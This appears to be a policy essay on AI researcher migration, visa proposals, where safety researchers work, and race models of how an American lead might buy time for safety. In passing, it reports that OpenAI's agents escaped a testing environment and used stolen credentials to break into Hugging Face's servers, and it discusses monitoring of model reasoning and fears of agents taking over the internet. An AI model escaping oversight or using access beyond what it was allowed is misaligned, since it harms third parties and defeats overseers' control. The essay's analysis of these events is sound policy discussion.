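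The fall in founders is larger than 5 per cent at most universities, because Gofman and Jin measured the change in one plus the number of founders, a common way to handle years with none. For the average university, which produced two AI founders every three years, the estimate means about 13 per cent fewer founders, or one fewer every twelve years.

The timing suggests that students missed out on knowledge. The largest effects followed departures four to six years before graduation, when many students had not yet enrolled and so never met the professor. Students whose professors left closer to graduation had already received some of their teaching. The effect was concentrated among master's and doctoral students, and among departures of professors who worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Departures had no detectable effect on founders of other software companies, who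 would also have suffered if the university or city had been in decline.

Gofman and Jin also tested whether the best students had gone elsewhere. In a sample of 424 doctoral students who had won prestigious fellowships, they found no sign that universities attracted fewer such students after professors left. They also found little evidence that the professors had taken their best students with them.

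But professors did not leave at random, so the study can't fully rule out other causes. The funding estimate also implies implausibly large effects for differences bigger than the typical one. The average university in the sample had only seven AI professors, and the estimate would imply that if one tenured professor left, students graduating four to six years later would raise 59 per cent less money.

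The study is even less informative about emigration. Gofman and Jin use "brain drain" to mean leaving a university for industry, and a professor who left Pittsburgh for Google usually stayed in the United States. A professor who moves from Zurich to Stanford keeps teaching, so American students gain the teaching that Swiss students lose. The work on Nazi Germany discussed earlier is closer to that situation. Doctoral students there did worse after their universities lost good scientists.

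The study also poses a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI down. Students founded fewer AI companies after their universities lost professors, so by that measure the losses slowed AI down. The case for keeping researchers in their home countries depends on teachers producing safety researchers and regulators, whom Gofman and Jin did not count. Some of the students who would otherwise have founded companies may have gone into government, safety research or jobs at Google.

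### Why safety researchers go to the Bay Area

London is clearly a large centre for AI safety research too, though nobody seems to publish a count of safety researchers by city. Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed the field twice, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked on AI safety full-time, 600 of them on technical problems. He counted by organisation, and some of the largest have staff on both sides of the Atlantic. If his estimate is about right, the hundred technical staff of the London-based AI Security Institute would equal about a sixth of the technical field, though the field has grown since and the definitions may not match.

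The San Francisco Bay Area is probably the largest center of AI safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and much of their safety staff in San Francisco. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether people could lose control of AI systems, and Redwood Research are across the bay in Berkeley. A safety researcher who moves there can change employers without moving again, and can meet the people who train the models she is worried about.

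Access to those models is the main reason to go. The companies keep their newest models, training records and internal monitoring to themselves, so an outsider may not find out that a safety method has stopped working until months after the staff do. Outsiders can get access by contract, as the British institute does, but a company can limit what they see and for how long. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Their report revealed a good deal about the scale of the attack, but they called the investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

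Safety researchers, like capability researchers, learn from working near each other. Studies of inventors suggest that an average newcomer increases colleagues' output by about 7 per cent of what one person produces in a year, and there is no obvious reason for the figure to be much different in safety research. Since many safety researchers are new to the field, moving to Berkeley may help them more than it would help an established professor.

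American visa rules also slow down safety research. People in the field describe colleagues who had to leave Berkeley because of visa problems, though nobody has published a count. Even a few such cases could matter in a field of around a thousand people. If 20 safety researchers have to leave, that is 2 per cent of the field, a far larger share than 20 researchers would be in capabilities.

*Strategic High Skill Immigration* adds that dangerous work is easier to limit when most researchers are in one country, because that country's government can impose the limit alone. When researchers are spread across many countries, any limit needs an international agreement, and each government can gain by cheating. Concentration is an advantage only if the government wants to use its power. It also makes everyone else depend on that government's judgement, and leaves foreign governments with fewer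 experts of their own to assess it.

### Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the summer's most serious break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

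OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but has not said publicly what the three did, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

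The researchers describe the events very differently:

- Korbak said that OpenAI gave one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and gave it only verbally. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
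- Balesni said that OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They also worry that OpenAI will use the affair to end its work with METR. They urge the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access, and to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

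Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, though it may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. The three researchers have an obvious interest in defending themselves, although their accounts are more detailed. Depending on whose account is correct, OpenAI either dismissed people for carelessness with secrets, as most employers would, or punished them for helping outsiders check its work. In either case, a company decides what its safety staff may tell outsiders and can end their access to its models in an afternoon.

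Government employees can't speak freely either. Staff at the AI Security Institute see unreleased models, so they have to keep the companies' secrets, and British officials can face prosecution for revealing some kinds of government information. The important difference is that the government doesn't lose money if a model's release is late. A minister might still dislike a report that embarrasses an important investor.

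The three researchers' careers also show what an American company can offer. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor, which he could hardly have done without access to them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can monitor this for signs of bad behaviour. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so safety can catch up. More than a thousand employees of AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for pacing in July 2026.

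Yet much of their earlier work happened in London. Wang had led a team at the AI Security Institute, where Korbak had also worked, and Balesni had helped start Apollo Research, a safety organisation there. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led the writing of an influential paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to read their models' reasoning. They had co-authors at several American companies. They could identify the problem and persuade others to take it seriously from London, but they moved to OpenAI to work on it with the newest models.

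### Country and employer

All of this suggests that a researcher's employer matters more than their country. The table gives examples of both.

| | Sells AI products | Does not sell AI products |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic | METR, Redwood Research |
| Elsewhere | Google DeepMind in London, Mistral in Paris, Moonshot AI in Beijing | AI Security Institute in London, LawZero in Montreal |

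Google DeepMind has a large safety team in London, but it also competes with OpenAI, and a California company owns it. Moonshot, like any American start-up, has investors who expect a return. A researcher who turns down OpenAI for one of these companies avoids little of the commercial pressure. Researchers can avoid most of that pressure without leaving the Bay Area if they join METR in Berkeley.

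For-profit companies can also pursue different approaches, and those approaches don't always make AI safer. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, thinks that today's chatbots are a dead end and wants to build systems that understand the physical world. His Paris start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is about five times the most that LawZero will receive from Canada and Germany. If LeCun is right about chatbots, his staying in Paris will have both widened the range of approaches and sped up capabilities.

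European law gives little reason to prefer one country over another. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If a French engineer moves from Paris to San Francisco, the model she helps build must meet the same rules when her new employer sells it in France. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, whether in Paris or San Francisco. Her move could still weaken enforcement if she would otherwise have worked for the European Commission's AI Office, which needs people who understand how companies train models.

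The safety effect of staying at home therefore depends on how many people would do a different kind of work there. Suppose that 100 European researchers could move to the United States, where 5 would work on safety and 95 on capabilities. At home, each capability researcher would get 85 per cent as much done, as estimated earlier. Each safety researcher would get only two-thirds as much done, because they would have less access to frontier models. The two-thirds figure and the numbers of people are invented.

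| Researchers who work on safety at home | Change in safety work | Change in capability work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −33% | −15% |
| 7 | −7% | −17% |
| 10 | +33% | −19% |

If researchers who stay in their home countries work on the same things they would have in the United States, safety research loses more than capability research. This reverses if staying leads just two more in every hundred to choose safety. Nobody has measured how many would. The number probably depends on whether institutes like the one in London have jobs for them, because the usual alternative is a commercial laboratory nearby.

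## Whether a larger American lead makes AI development safer

When a researcher moves from a Beijing AI company to one in San Francisco, the American lead widens whatever she works on, because American developers gain a researcher and Chinese developers lose one. Some people think a wider lead is worth faster progress in frontier AI capabilities, because a developer that is well ahead can stop and check its work without falling behind.

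*Strategic High Skill Immigration* bases its case for recruitment largely on the idea that a larger American lead makes AI development safer. If talented people can move freely, they gather in the countries that treat them best, and those countries pull further ahead in AI. Their developers then face less competitive pressure and can spend more on designing and releasing systems safely. A single government could also limit the work on its own.

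The post compares researchers with uranium. If one country had controlled the world's uranium before anyone built an atomic bomb, others would have had little reason to join a race they could not win. The post also argues that a contest for researchers is safer than a contest to build weapons because it mostly moves a fixed number of people around. The worst effect it identifies is that a weapons engineer may be more productive in one country than in another. That difference in productivity is the first step of the argument that recruitment speeds up AI, so it needs more attention than the post gives it. Uranium is also a poor comparison because a thief can get a trained AI model by copying its files, which is impossible with uranium.

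### How a team can spend its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

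A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have abilities of 1.0 and 0.8, both know these abilities, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.4. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while losing would be worth only 0.3 (a 0.6 chance that the leader succeeds, times 0.5). So the follower cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own in response.

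This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. To win, the follower would then have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.2. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower no longer gains by taking more risk. The leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

More generally, if the gap in ability is Δ, the follower gains by undercutting the leader whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e). Rearranging gives the highest level of safety the leader can afford:

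> Leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

| Gap in ability | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

When a researcher leaves the follower for the leader, the gap between them grows by the leader's gain plus the follower's loss. If the leader gains 0.03 and the follower loses 0.02, a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.25, and at an enmity of 0.5 the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 per cent. A recruit from a country with no team in the race widens the gap by only 0.03, and the chance falls to 54 per cent.

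### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculate the average danger when each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, ability matters a lot and a team gains little by skipping precautions. The figures in the table come from their formulas with μ set to 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
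|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity raises the danger in every row, and more teams usually do too. A team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins. With five equally matched teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, so cutting corners is less likely to hurt it. But more teams can lower the danger when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. At a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

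Teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, never take more risks than teams that know something, and often take fewer. This complicates the argument that a larger lead makes AI development safer. If nobody knows who is ahead, a wider lead has no effect on safety, because the leader doesn't know it has room to be careful. A lead makes teams more cautious only if they can measure it, but measuring it makes the race more dangerous on average.

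Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams and encouraging them to merge. Recruitment would reduce the number of teams only if a rival team gave up for lack of people. That is unlikely in China, because most Chinese AI researchers now stay there.

### American companies race one another

The race model does not include when dangerous systems arrive. If every team becomes more capable by the same amount, the model's results stay the same, although in reality dangerous systems would arrive sooner. The model can therefore show how much a lead helps, but not whether that benefit justifies the extra speed.

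The argument that a larger lead makes AI development safer also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that carelessness has slowed OpenAI too. The company lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If steadier work avoids such setbacks, some precautions cause no overall delay, and a company can take them without having a lead.

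Another assumption is that the leading company believes AI is dangerous. David Sacks, one of President Trump's advisers on AI, thinks that fears about AI harming people are overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. A chief executive who agreed with him would have no reason to use a longer lead to work on safety.

The biggest problem is that the model describes competing teams, not countries. Suppose two American companies have abilities of 1.0 and 0.95, the best Chinese company has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety depends on its lead over the second company, so its safety is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, even though the United States is far ahead of China. Recruits leave that figure unchanged if they improve both American companies equally, and lower it if they join the second company.

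If the two American companies kept to the same pace, by agreement or by law, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The argument for a larger lead therefore depends heavily on its second half, that one government can regulate what several could not.

### How far ahead American models are

Stanford HAI's estimate of a 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models comes from Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. According to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 in March 2026 and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview scored 1,464. DeepSeek's R1 had briefly come within 0.4 per cent of the leading American model in February 2025.

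The percentage itself means very little. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any model. The 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time:

> 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

That advantage is small, but it reflects which answers people prefer. The models could differ much more in their skill at AI research or at breaking into computers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". Arena had already shown smaller gaps, so the Chinese state-owned newspaper was either using another measure or wrong about the record.

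Estimates of the lead in months are more useful here, because a developer could use that time to be more cautious. In November 2026 Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end, and mentions export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). These estimates require more judgement than an Arena score, because someone has to decide which older American model a Chinese one matches.

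Suppose the lead is eight months and American developers cut their speed in half while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead is gone after 16 months, and the Americans have gained eight months to work on safety. They can never gain more than the length of the lead unless Chinese developers slow down too. Chinese developers might slow down, because they learn from American models and would have less to learn from.

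Parrack thinks the United States can slow down anyway, because its main advantage is compute. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China (Wang says roughly seven). A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could then match the Chinese company's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use much of the rest for safety and security.

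If he is right, the argument for recruiting researchers is weaker. A lead based on chips depends mainly on who can buy them, so a few thousand extra researchers would make little difference to it.

### Whether leaders would spend a lead on caution

In 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to say publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

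His September plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a company is doing but doesn't slow the company down. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support.

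Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. A lead of six to nine months would not allow that much extra time on its own, so his plan also relied on weakening China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them.

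Critics attacked the September plan for different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, saw it as helping China. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks said the companies were free to slow down and should stop asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, over government approvals.

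Sacks has a point, since a company with a comfortable lead doesn't need anyone's permission to slow down. The companies asked for a collective slowdown, which suggests they didn't think their leads over one another were comfortable.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He still opposed a pause. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to help build better ones.

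The delay is the best evidence so far of a leader giving up part of its lead. Six weeks is 15 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to nine months. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest competitor was three months behind, Anthropic gave up nearly half of its advantage. But this is one company's account of one decision, and outsiders can't know when the training would otherwise have begun. Part of the delay also served to protect the lead, since a company whose models are easy to steal could soon lose its lead.

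Amodei believes that a company at the front can influence others to adopt safer practices, but he acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify racing to the front. But he agreed with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

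On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each limit. The limits would change over time, and AI companies would agree on them, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

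In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, because a limit that moves can still slow a company down if somebody else decides whether its safeguards are good enough. But Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and their proposal depends on competitors agreeing, so they were not offering to give up a lead.

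The American government has the power over its companies that the 2017 post discussed, but has barely used it to slow them down. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal regulation was "almost unimaginable this year". Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

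### Spies and returning researchers

The 2017 post treats espionage as a serious concern. It cites an estimate that spies sped up the Soviet nuclear programme by a year, and notes that stealing software can transfer much more progress at once than stealing a blueprint. The post also lists Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Germany, among the physicists who chose to work for the United States because they did not want the Nazis to get the atomic bomb first. Fuchs also passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which makes the example more troubling than the post seems to acknowledge.

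The post suggests strict security, such as computers with no outside connection, but notes that secrecy slows research because fewer people can give feedback. Anyone who wants AI to slow down might welcome the slower pace. The post also proposes recruiting people when they are young, so that they form their friendships and loyalties in America.

Keeping foreigners out would not protect a lead from theft, because hackers can steal from abroad. Parrack argues that the American lead is an illusion if China can distil American models, steal their files or copy their secret methods overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND report for the view that companies are not on course to stop a determined government. A slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. If they don't improve it, recruits will speed up AI development in both countries and the lead will hardly grow.

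People can also take knowledge home legally. One concern in the post is Chinese programmes that offered returning researchers grants worth more than $400,000. The post suggests keeping foreigners out of the most sensitive work until they become citizens, but notes that this could damage international cooperation on AI. Making permanent residence easier to get would also help, since some students go home only because they can't get it. Most leading Chinese researchers in America stay, but one who leaves can matter a great deal, as the founder of Moonshot AI did.

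A rival government might respond by stopping its researchers from leaving. The post argues that such a country would struggle to attract immigrants, who would fear being trapped. That would do little to deter China, which recruits few foreign researchers anyway.

### Alarmed rivals and concentrated power

A wider lead may also frighten the country that is behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China's first response to the September essay was hostile. Amodei's plan had combined cooperation with a tighter blockade on chips, and Chinese officials had good reason to pay attention to the blockade.

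In the race model, a larger lead makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does, so alarm that raises enmity could cancel the benefit. With a gap of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5. If recruitment widens the gap to 0.3 but alarm raises enmity to 0.75, the leader's safety falls to 0.4.

Enmity between countries can also fall. In his second essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Recruiting individual researchers is less provocative than cutting off a country's chip supply, particularly if the researchers want to leave.

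The most extreme risk the post describes is that a dictator could take over whichever country had gathered most of the world's talent and then rule permanently. The post argues that a tyranny would struggle to stay ahead, because important work also happens elsewhere, for example at DeepMind in London, and because copying is easier than inventing. Both points are reasonable, but they count equally against the post's main argument, because for the same reasons other countries could also catch up with a democracy that is trying to be careful.

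Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States will still control AI once it is powerful enough to determine which country dominates.

One reader of the 2017 post objected that researchers at American companies don't necessarily give the American government a lead. In 2018, for instance, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its staff protested, though it has since become more willing to do military work. The objection matters less for safety than for defence, because a government can regulate a company that refuses to work for it. But officials who can't see what the leading companies are doing may not know how large the lead is or when to use it.

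### What a recruit must add to the lead

The same recruit may bring dangerous capabilities sooner and widen the lead, so the two effects need a common measure. One is the time available for safety work before a dangerous system goes into use. That is the time until the leader can build the system, plus whatever part of its lead it then spends waiting. A recruit increases the total if:

> Share of the extra lead spent on caution × days added to the lead > days by which the frontier arrives sooner

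If leaders spend half of any extra lead on caution, the lead must grow by more than two days to outweigh each day lost, or by more than five days if they spend a fifth.

In an earlier example, a thousand newcomers join leading American companies that employ 10,000 researchers, and better methods arrive about ten days sooner. If the newcomers all come from Chinese companies that also employ 10,000 researchers in total, those companies are set back by about ten days. The table also shows the effect if half of the American gain leaks to China.

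| Where the thousand would otherwise work | Days sooner in the US | Days added to the lead | Share of extra lead needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, no leaks | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| China, half leaks | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Europe, no leaks | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Europe, half leaks | 10 | 5 | Impossible |

Anthropic's delay suggests that roughly a fifth of the lead over China would go to safety, well below the share in every row of the table. On this measure, recruitment leaves less time for safety, though a few days either way would hardly matter.

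The result changes if waiting is more valuable once dangerous models exist. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. If a day of waiting once a dangerous model exists is worth three days now, spending a fifth of the lead on caution is worth as much as spending three-fifths of it now. The lead then has to grow by only about 1.7 days for each day lost. Recruiting from China increases the lead enough if nothing leaks, but falls slightly short if there are leaks. If a law also made American companies spend half of their lead on caution, recruiting from Europe would increase the lead enough too, provided little leaked.

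Few European AI researchers would have gone to China, so recruiting them to the United States takes almost nothing away from Chinese companies. This weakens the case for the visa proposed in *Congress should create a new visa for AI talent from NATO allies* (Guerra, 2024), which is meant partly to deprive China of top researchers at little risk to security. Guerra also expects the recruits to carry some knowledge home, which he counts as a benefit to allies.

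Recruits from China carry a greater risk of espionage, but they are the only ones in the table whose move slows a rival. How much it does so depends on the job they give up. Recruiting a researcher who would otherwise have joined DeepSeek slows a Chinese company, but recruiting one who would have spent the next few years at a university with few chips and little contact with industry hardly slows Chinese companies at all.

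## Visa and funding policies that separate safety from capabilities

American visa rules treat researchers who make AI safer the same as those who make it more powerful. A policy that distinguished between them could slow capabilities without losing safety work. The best-known proposals for slowing AI through immigration law don't make this distinction and are simply meant to keep immigrants out of AI.

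### Keeping immigrants out of AI

Effective altruists have debated one such proposal online. It lists three options for the American government: ending skilled visa programmes, barring people on work visas from some or all AI work, or using research funding to steer immigrants into other fields. The proposer thought that Democrats might accept the second and third, and that the political right could use all three.

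A foreign student in the United States objected that AI work is too hard to define. Economists run regressions almost every day, and this method of fitting a line to data can count as machine learning. A visa officer who took that literally would turn away economists, even though the proposal meant to let them in. Economists can also join technology companies and help them earn money to spend on AI.

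The government could avoid some of this with a narrower rule that keeps visa holders out of companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computing. Most economists would be unaffected, but so would a university researcher who finds a better training method using small models.

Another critic pointed out that citizens could still do the same work, and doubted that a rule for immigrants alone would be much easier to pass than one for everybody. The proposer replied, correctly, that American law already treats foreigners differently, for example by protecting American doctors from foreign competition and reserving some federal jobs for citizens and permanent residents. Most leading AI researchers in America took their first degree abroad, but many now have green cards or citizenship, so a ban would mainly affect students and recent arrivals. Companies could give some of their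 jobs to Americans. They could also move others abroad, as they did under earlier visa limits. The ban would keep out foreign safety researchers too, unless the government exempted them, and it would then also have to define who counts as one.

Several critics thought the campaign was politically hopeless, and one warned that it would make AI safety advocates less credible among Democrats. The proposer agreed that skilled immigration would not end, because right-wing populists don't end it even when they win elections. The $100,000 fee has since shown that a government will severely restrict skilled visas, though for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Lawfare notes that the second Trump administration has not made AI talent a priority in immigration policy. When Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, discussed the AI workforce, he talked mostly about electricians and other people who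 build data centres.

The proposer also argued that if people who fear AI won't support even temporary changes to immigration law, they can't think the danger is very great. This argument is weak because anyone who backs an unpopular measure risks their reputation for a tiny chance of changing the law, and would share any benefit with everyone else.

One commenter suggested letting in more people who don't work in technology. The economist Lant Pritchett has argued that immigration limits push companies to replace workers with machines. Lorry drivers earn about $23 an hour in America and $4 in developing countries, but American firms can't hire the cheaper drivers, so they invest in automation. More foreign drivers might delay self-driving lorries, but they would do little to slow the leading AI developers, which sell mostly to programmers and office workers.

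### Sending Chinese researchers to other countries

Another commenter suggested encouraging other countries to admit more Chinese scientists and engineers, as a way to slow AI progress in China without speeding it up in the United States. A suitable country would need enough of an AI industry to attract them, but not so much that their move would speed up frontier AI development. It would also have to be welcoming and have immigration laws that campaigners could realistically change. The commenter ruled out Britain because DeepMind is there, but thought Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore were plausible.

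But these countries would also attract people who would otherwise have gone to the United States. The commenter therefore thought the idea's merit depended on which mattered more, the overall speed of AI or the gap between the West and China.

The earlier guesses were that a researcher who does 1 unit of work a year in the United States would do about 0.75 in China and 0.9 in Canada. The table applies these guesses to 100 Chinese researchers who go to Canada.

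| Would otherwise have worked in China | Would otherwise have worked in the US | Change in world research | China loses | US loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | −5 | 15 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | +2.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 69 | 31 | +7 | 52 | 31 |

The policy reduces world research only if fewer than 40 of the 100 would have stayed in China. It widens the American lead only if more than 57 would have stayed, assuming the two countries have the same number of researchers. Between those numbers, it does neither. The last row uses the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who now work in China. On that estimate, the policy would slightly increase world research and set China back more than America. The frontier could still slow if American companies do most of the work that advances it, because they would lose 31 researchers.

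Attracting these people would be hard. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 authors from two leading AI conferences in 2019. Among those living elsewhere, 58 per cent saw at least a one-in-four chance of moving to the United States within three years, compared with 28 per cent for Canada, 25 per cent for Switzerland and 16 per cent for France. Switzerland and France appealed least to people with first degrees from China or America. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 53 per cent thought they might well move to China.

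Only 21 respondents lived in China, so we can learn little from the survey about the people this policy would have to attract. Chinese AI companies have also grown enormously since it was conducted. Still, 91 per cent of respondents said that professional opportunities affected where they would move, while just under half mentioned how easy it was to immigrate. A new visa without good jobs would probably attract few people. But good jobs would make the host country more like Britain, and the commenter ruled out Britain.

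### Letting people in but keeping them from frontier models

A separate proposal is to give many more Chinese graduates green cards while restricting their access to frontier AI. The aim is to concentrate AI development in the United States so that the American government could slow it down on its own. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. If the government put frontier AI methods on the control list, companies could share them with Chinese staff only with a licence, which would require a background check.

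This would separate frontier work from other AI work, but according to the proposal itself, immigrants in neighbouring jobs would free Americans to work at the frontier. The export rules also don't treat permanent residents as foreign, so the restriction would no longer apply to researchers once they received green cards. Until then, it would keep Chinese safety researchers away from the models they most need to study.

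### American proposals to attract AI talent

Most American proposals on AI immigration treat faster progress as the goal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the United States needs foreign talent for "AI dominance". IFP's *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025) makes 11 recommendations, most of which the government could carry out without a new law. Guerra, writing for the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, calls for a visa for AI experts from allied countries. Burke, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, calls for one for founders. The federation's *Unlocking American Competitiveness* supports an easier route for exchange visitors on J-1 visas.

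| Proposal | Who would benefit most | Would it help safety researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse more than 300,000 unused green cards (IFP) | People waiting for permanent residence through work | Yes, like everyone else in the queue |
| Renew work visas without leaving the country (IFP) | H-1B and O-1 holders who travel | Yes |
| Let spouses of O-1 holders work (IFP) | Accomplished researchers with families | Yes |
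| Process founders' applications faster (IFP) | Start-up founders | Only those starting companies |
| Recruit from Chinese AI laboratories for defence (IFP) | People the Pentagon selects | Hardly |
| Visa for AI experts from NATO and Five Eyes countries (Guerra) | People with a master's degree and a strong record | Some |
| Visa for founders with American investors (Burke) | Founders from friendly countries | Very few |
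| Exempt more J-1 holders from two years at home (Federation of American Scientists) | Exchange visitors | Yes, especially fellows |

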